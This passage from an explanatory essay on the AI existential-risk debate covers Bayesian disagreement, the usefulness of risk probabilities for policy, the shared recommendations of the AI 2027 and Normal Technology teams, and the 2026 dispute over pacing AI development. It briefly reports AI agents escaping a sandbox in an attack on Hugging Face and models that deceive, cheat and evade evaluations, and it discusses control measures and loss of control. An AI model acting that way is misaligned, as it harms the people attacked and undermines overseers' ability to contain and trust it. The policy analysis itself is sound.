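Carlsmith, unusually, applies the skeptics' method to himself. He writes that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions generally turn out to be wrong. He adds that the people he talks to most are heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but says this was difficult.

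### Why the same evidence does not bring people together

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the starting point matters. A researcher multiplies their initial odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. If a skeptic and a concerned researcher agree that the same evidence is five times more likely if the danger is real, both multiply their odds by five, and the ratio between their odds stays the same.

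| | Skeptic | Concerned researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 4 |
| Probability before | 0.1% | 20% |
| Odds after | 5 to 1,000 | 5 to 4 |
| Probability after | 0.5% | 56% |

The starting points are close to the medians in the eight-week debate. Neither person has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55. The skeptic would need five independent pieces of evidence this strong to consider the danger more likely than not. Incidents that share a cause, such as the same training method, do not count as independent.

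People also disagree about the factor. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed Bengio, but Ng told a conference in New Delhi that incidents like it are "engineering problems to be solved", as NDTV Profit reports, and he credited OpenAI with taking security more seriously afterwards. Someone who thinks badly secured tests would produce such attacks in any case should use a factor of 1 and stay at 0.1%. If they also see OpenAI's response as a sign that developers correct their mistakes, they might use a factor of one half, which lowers their estimate to 0.05%. A concerned researcher who keeps the factor of 5 still goes to 56%. The higher estimate then goes from about 200 times the lower one to about 1,100 times.

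Bayes' theorem does rule out becoming more worried after every incident but no less worried after a year without one. Suppose the concerned researcher arrived at the factor of 5 by giving such an attack a 50% chance in any year if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. A year without an attack would then have a 50% chance if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it is not, so it should lower the researcher's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 12%. A skeptic who calls every incident an ordinary engineering fault has a similar problem unless they can describe an incident that they would not explain that way.

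### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic.

The first way to estimate the risk is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and conclude that none shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. This objection applies to the skeptics' base rates as much as to anyone else's.

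Forecasters have no theory of technological progress and government that is good enough to estimate the risk from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, by contrast, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Grey and Segerie, who take the risk from AI seriously, agree that no standard method exists for calculating it.

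That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters estimated 1% or less. More thinking may not help much without more evidence. When Kauk had language models reason for longer about the risk, their estimates barely changed, but their stated uncertainty grew, mostly towards higher risk.

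A good track record cannot show that such judgments are accurate, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for overestimating rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Only about one event in 100 is rare enough for their forecasts to differ, and the penalty each time is tiny. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score higher.

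Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a democratic government restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the free release of AI models, it owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. They therefore think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They do not object to forecasting as research or to forecasts of AI milestones. They say governments should adopt policies that help across a range of possible risks.

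*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can describe a person's uncertainty about a unique event. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to their argument, since they say they accept such probabilities in principle and object to how unreliable the estimates of existential risk from AI are.

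A reader's comment on the essay raised a better objection, asking whether uncertainty weakens both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it. The thought experiment about forecasters has the same weakness when used as an argument for calm. It shows that a track record can't distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, which is no reason to prefer the lower figure.

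A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge it, because doing nothing means acting as if the risk were low. Words like "negligible" are also estimates, but vaguer. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that numbers can confuse people. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

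Risk specialists have long worked with poor data. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that they often use subjective probabilities, but describe the evidence behind each one and how strong it is. An assessor can also give a range and compare it to something familiar, such as the chance of heads on one coin toss or on two in a row. When no historical record exists, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing step by step how a hazard could lead to harm. These methods work only for scenarios that somebody has thought of, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that with the most advanced AI, people may be unable to imagine all the relevant events.

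Governments may not need an exact figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) declines to predict the risk and asks how much of it a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. The same approach works for a single policy. If a policy costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the policy removes a fraction f of the risk p, it is worth adopting when

p × f × L > C

Suppose a policy would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe would. The policy is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. The skeptic in the Bayesian example, who puts the risk at 0.5%, should therefore reject it, and the concerned researcher should accept it whether the true figure is 10% or 56%. If the policy cost a hundred times less, the threshold would be 0.02%, and both should accept it.

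Richards and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, worry about what happens if the loss, L, is infinite. Any probability above zero would then justify any effort to prevent it, however large. Pascal's wager uses the same logic to argue that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The worry is a good objection to arguments based on a one-in-a-billion risk, but it does not refute someone who puts the risk at 10%, because at that probability even a finite loss would justify a large effort.

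### Arguments about motive

When arguments and numbers don't settle a dispute, people often question their opponents' motives. Ng told his audience in New Delhi that frightening people brings AI companies publicity, investors who conclude that the technology must be very powerful, and regulations that would block cheaper, freely available rivals. Steve Eisman, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, said the companies are "trying to manufacture a crisis" to get regulation that protects them (Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that everyone with a story about humanity's end "is selling you something".

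*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at about 10 to 25% while continuing to build the technology. They may not believe their own figures, or they may think that rivals would build it anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in AI safety circles, giving a high estimate has also become a way to show commitment to the cause.

But the people who play down the risk have interests too. Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, Mark Zuckerberg runs one of those companies, and both oppose a broad slowdown. LeCun runs a start-up with a rival approach, Ng founded a company that teaches people to use AI, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google. Russell suspects that some AI researchers deny the danger out of tribalism, because they see any warning as an attack on their field.

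Theories about motives are also easy to adjust. Stanford GSB (2017) reported Ng complaining that talk of evil AI was covering up the real problem, job losses. By 2026 he was saying that companies use talk of job losses for publicity. He also sees September's warnings as a PR campaign, but according to Constantin, The Next Web's reporting found imitation rather than coordination.

Richards and colleagues disagree with warnings of existential risk but think most of the researchers who make them are sincere. Alan Turing worried about machines more intelligent than people long before there were AI companies to promote. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the leaders of today's AI companies may be acting out of self-interest, but argue that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

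If a company would issue a self-interested warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning has a Bayes factor of 1 and, by Bayes' theorem, should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The same is true of reassurance that a chipmaker would offer either way.

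## What do the two camps agree should be done?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still support the same measure if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks on either view. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" predict very different futures, but a joint essay by the two teams in November 2025 identified many such measures. The essay did not address whether anybody should slow AI down, the question that dominated the public argument in 2026.

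### The joint essay

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the online magazine Asterisk, grew out of a workshop hosted by the Georgetown research center CSET in July 2025. Members of both teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft of the essay, and the teams revised it until it represented their views.

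Neither team had changed its mind about the long run. Much of their agreement concerns what would follow if the other team's forecast were right. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both teams expect AI to behave like earlier technologies. For example, they expect that when AI takes over one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up only moderately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think AI would first have to learn slowly from real-world use.

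Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", since its median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

| Shared forecast, November 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028 | Largely confirmed, and early: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, though the best standard score is 81.2% |
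| Before strong AGI, AI speeds up research, but not dramatically | Strained: METR estimates that progress at Anthropic became almost twice as fast, and guesses that AI caused most of the change |
| Before strong AGI, AI cannot work alone for long | Strained: the best models can complete some software tasks that take people a week |
| AI will not independently discover new science before 2029 | Strained, at least in mathematics |
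| AI systems stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss | Supported: OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029 | Open, but the *AI 2027* authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody slows development |

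Each of the strained forecasts was too cautious, even though the *AI 2027* team had signed them too. The one about science is the hardest to judge. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI failed to add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. But mathematics is unusually easy to check and requires no laboratory, so the forecast may still hold for biology or medicine, where discoveries depend on experiments.

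The speedup at Anthropic is also well short of an intelligence explosion. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

### What both teams recommend

Both teams think alignment is unsolved. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They support alignment research, including work on scalable oversight and readable reasoning, but also want controls that still work when alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to remain useful as AI advances, but the *AI 2027* team expects them to fail against increasingly superhuman systems and so considers alignment essential. Each team can cite the Hugging Face attack, because a sandbox failed to contain current agents but stricter isolation probably would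 have.

Neither team would let current AI run critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decision-making on its own. The *AI 2027* team might allow this one day, after rigorous proof that a system was aligned or under control. Both teams would require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to evaluate systems both during training and at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems. They think governments need enough in-house experts to follow what the companies are doing.

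The teams also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Wider use shows what AI does badly and lets defenders use AI against threats such as cyberattacks.

Most notably, both camps want companies to report new capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly. They disagree about whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, but both say rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, because nobody outside the company could oversee it or prepare for it.

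Narayanan went further in a July 2026 talk, which he published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past, and that people should take that possibility seriously. In September, he wrote that a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He does not think Anthropic's figures show that such a loop is close, but he and the concerned researchers now both want governments to watch for one.

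The essay represents the views of only a few people, and others in both camps would reject parts of it. For example, audits will not seem enough to someone who believes, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a Washington State public affairs channel, that superintelligence built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong".

### The case for precaution

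In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Yoshua Bengio argued for acting before the danger is certain. He pointed out that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Since a failure could be permanent, he thinks that people need very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about, and that the skeptics' arguments fall well short of that.

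His argument also depends on how long governments take to act. New laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades, so governments that wait until AGI is clearly close may have no time left to prepare.

Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by saying the probabilities are not tiny. He cites the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though he accepts that such figures alone cannot justify a policy. He adds that the losses need not be infinite, because AI could do unacceptable damage well short of extinction.

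He also doesn't trust companies to take enough precautions by themselves, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He compares them to fossil fuel companies and to drug companies before strict regulation. By September 2026 he was more alarmed, and he signed the paper that asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

### The case against drastic precaution

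The main drawback of delay is that people have to wait for whatever good AI would do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The median skeptic in the eight-week debate put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and should reject the delay even if it removed all the risk. The median concerned participant put the risk at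 20% and should accept the delay if it removed a fiftieth of it.

However, a skeptic who thinks AI advances slowly should also expect less benefit from it each year. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, the threshold falls to 0.0075 percentage points, so the skeptic should accept the delay if it removes a sixteenth of the risk. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold further.

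Another objection is that precaution could give a few people too much power. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will increasingly determine what information people see. Financial Express reports that Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in an August 2026 manifesto. But unregulated progress could concentrate power too. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI research sped up, that head start could give one company a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Bengio also fears concentrated power, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to put independent scientists and members of the public on their boards. LeCun's concern is a good reason to be careful about who regulates AI and how,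 but it does not show that leaving AI unregulated is safer.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major goal. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, whose harms would be familiar ones such as inequality. Resilience is a good defense against cyberattacks and other harms that society can survive. It would help less against a permanent loss of control, because nobody could recover from that, although well-defended computers and infrastructure would make it harder for an AI to take control.

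Some opponents of precaution assume there is plenty of time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to focus on more urgent harms and said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a human technician. About a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research. The forecast may still be right about superintelligence, but the evidence for it changed much faster than governments usually pass laws.

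### Two ways to be wrong

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Act early** | The measures cost something but may prevent a catastrophe | Benefits arrive later, and regulators or large companies may gain too much power |
| **Wait** | Safeguards may come too late to prevent a permanent loss | Benefits arrive sooner, and nobody pays for unnecessary safeguards |

Bengio is most afraid that people will wait too long to address a real danger, while LeCun worries more about acting against one that doesn't exist. But possible actions range from publishing a safety report to banning advanced AI, and a measure that takes little money or effort wastes little if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Acting can also fail, or even increase the danger, if it slows careful developers and lets careless ones overtake them.

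Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on risks from AI, described a dilemma for governments. Early rules may be badly designed because people understand the risks poorly, but research good enough to support better rules could take decades. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggested doing what software companies do: release an early version and keep improving it. A company might promise to add certain safeguards if its models gain a particular dangerous ability, and revise the promise as it learns more. Mistakes do less harm under this approach, but only if companies make their promises stricter, as well as looser, when the evidence calls for it.

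| Measure | If the danger is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | People find problems earlier | Products become more reliable, at some cost to companies |
| No independent AI control of critical systems | A misaligned system can do less damage | Fewer ordinary accidents, but some lost efficiency |
| Developing ways to slow AI later | Governments can act when they need to | Modest expense, and some risk that officials misuse the power |
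| A waiting period before new models do AI research | People can examine each generation | Research slows somewhat |
| A general pause | Researchers gain time, if rivals also pause | People wait longer for treatments and other benefits |

Audits and limits on critical systems make sense on either view, because ordinary faults are common enough to justify them. Fist and Khan call for "low-regret" measures of this kind, which would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Skeptics have less reason to support a pause, because its main benefit is preventing a danger they think is very unlikely.

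The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks the pause some researchers proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use extra time much better. Even people who would not slow AI yet therefore have a reason to develop the means now.

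### The dispute over pace in 2026

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees asked the American government in *Pacing the Frontier* to back international work on technical and regulatory ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

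The companies reacted differently to the letter. Anthropic welcomed it, and OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

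On September 12, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

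Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because it would begin inside a company.

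Both governments whose cooperation Amodei needs were hostile. Donald Trump called fears of rogue AI a hoax and said slowing down would let China get ahead. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times newspaper called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Coordination among companies also faces a legal obstacle. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in California on September 18 argue that the leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, because customers would get less for their subscriptions.

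Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from rules that keep its rivals behind it, so Karpf's objection is a strong argument for letting governments decide.

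On November 30, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and the pace of AI development in general. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and put general releases of new frontier models on hold.

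The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model could help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Over ten generations of models, the waiting periods would total 140 days at 14 days each, or about two and a half years at 90 days each. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

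Critics who want stricter rules were unimpressed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

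Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside evaluators have also received less access than Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. This weakens outside evaluation, which both camps support, because auditors who cannot see the important evidence cannot reassure skeptics or concerned researchers.

Other companies have not matched Anthropic's delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. The extra year or two he hopes for would therefore use up the American lead unless China also slowed down or chip export controls held it back. Bengio suggested in 2024 that advanced chips could be made to run only code approved by an authority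 both countries had chosen, so that each could check that the other was keeping an agreement. He warned that this would fail if somebody found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power.
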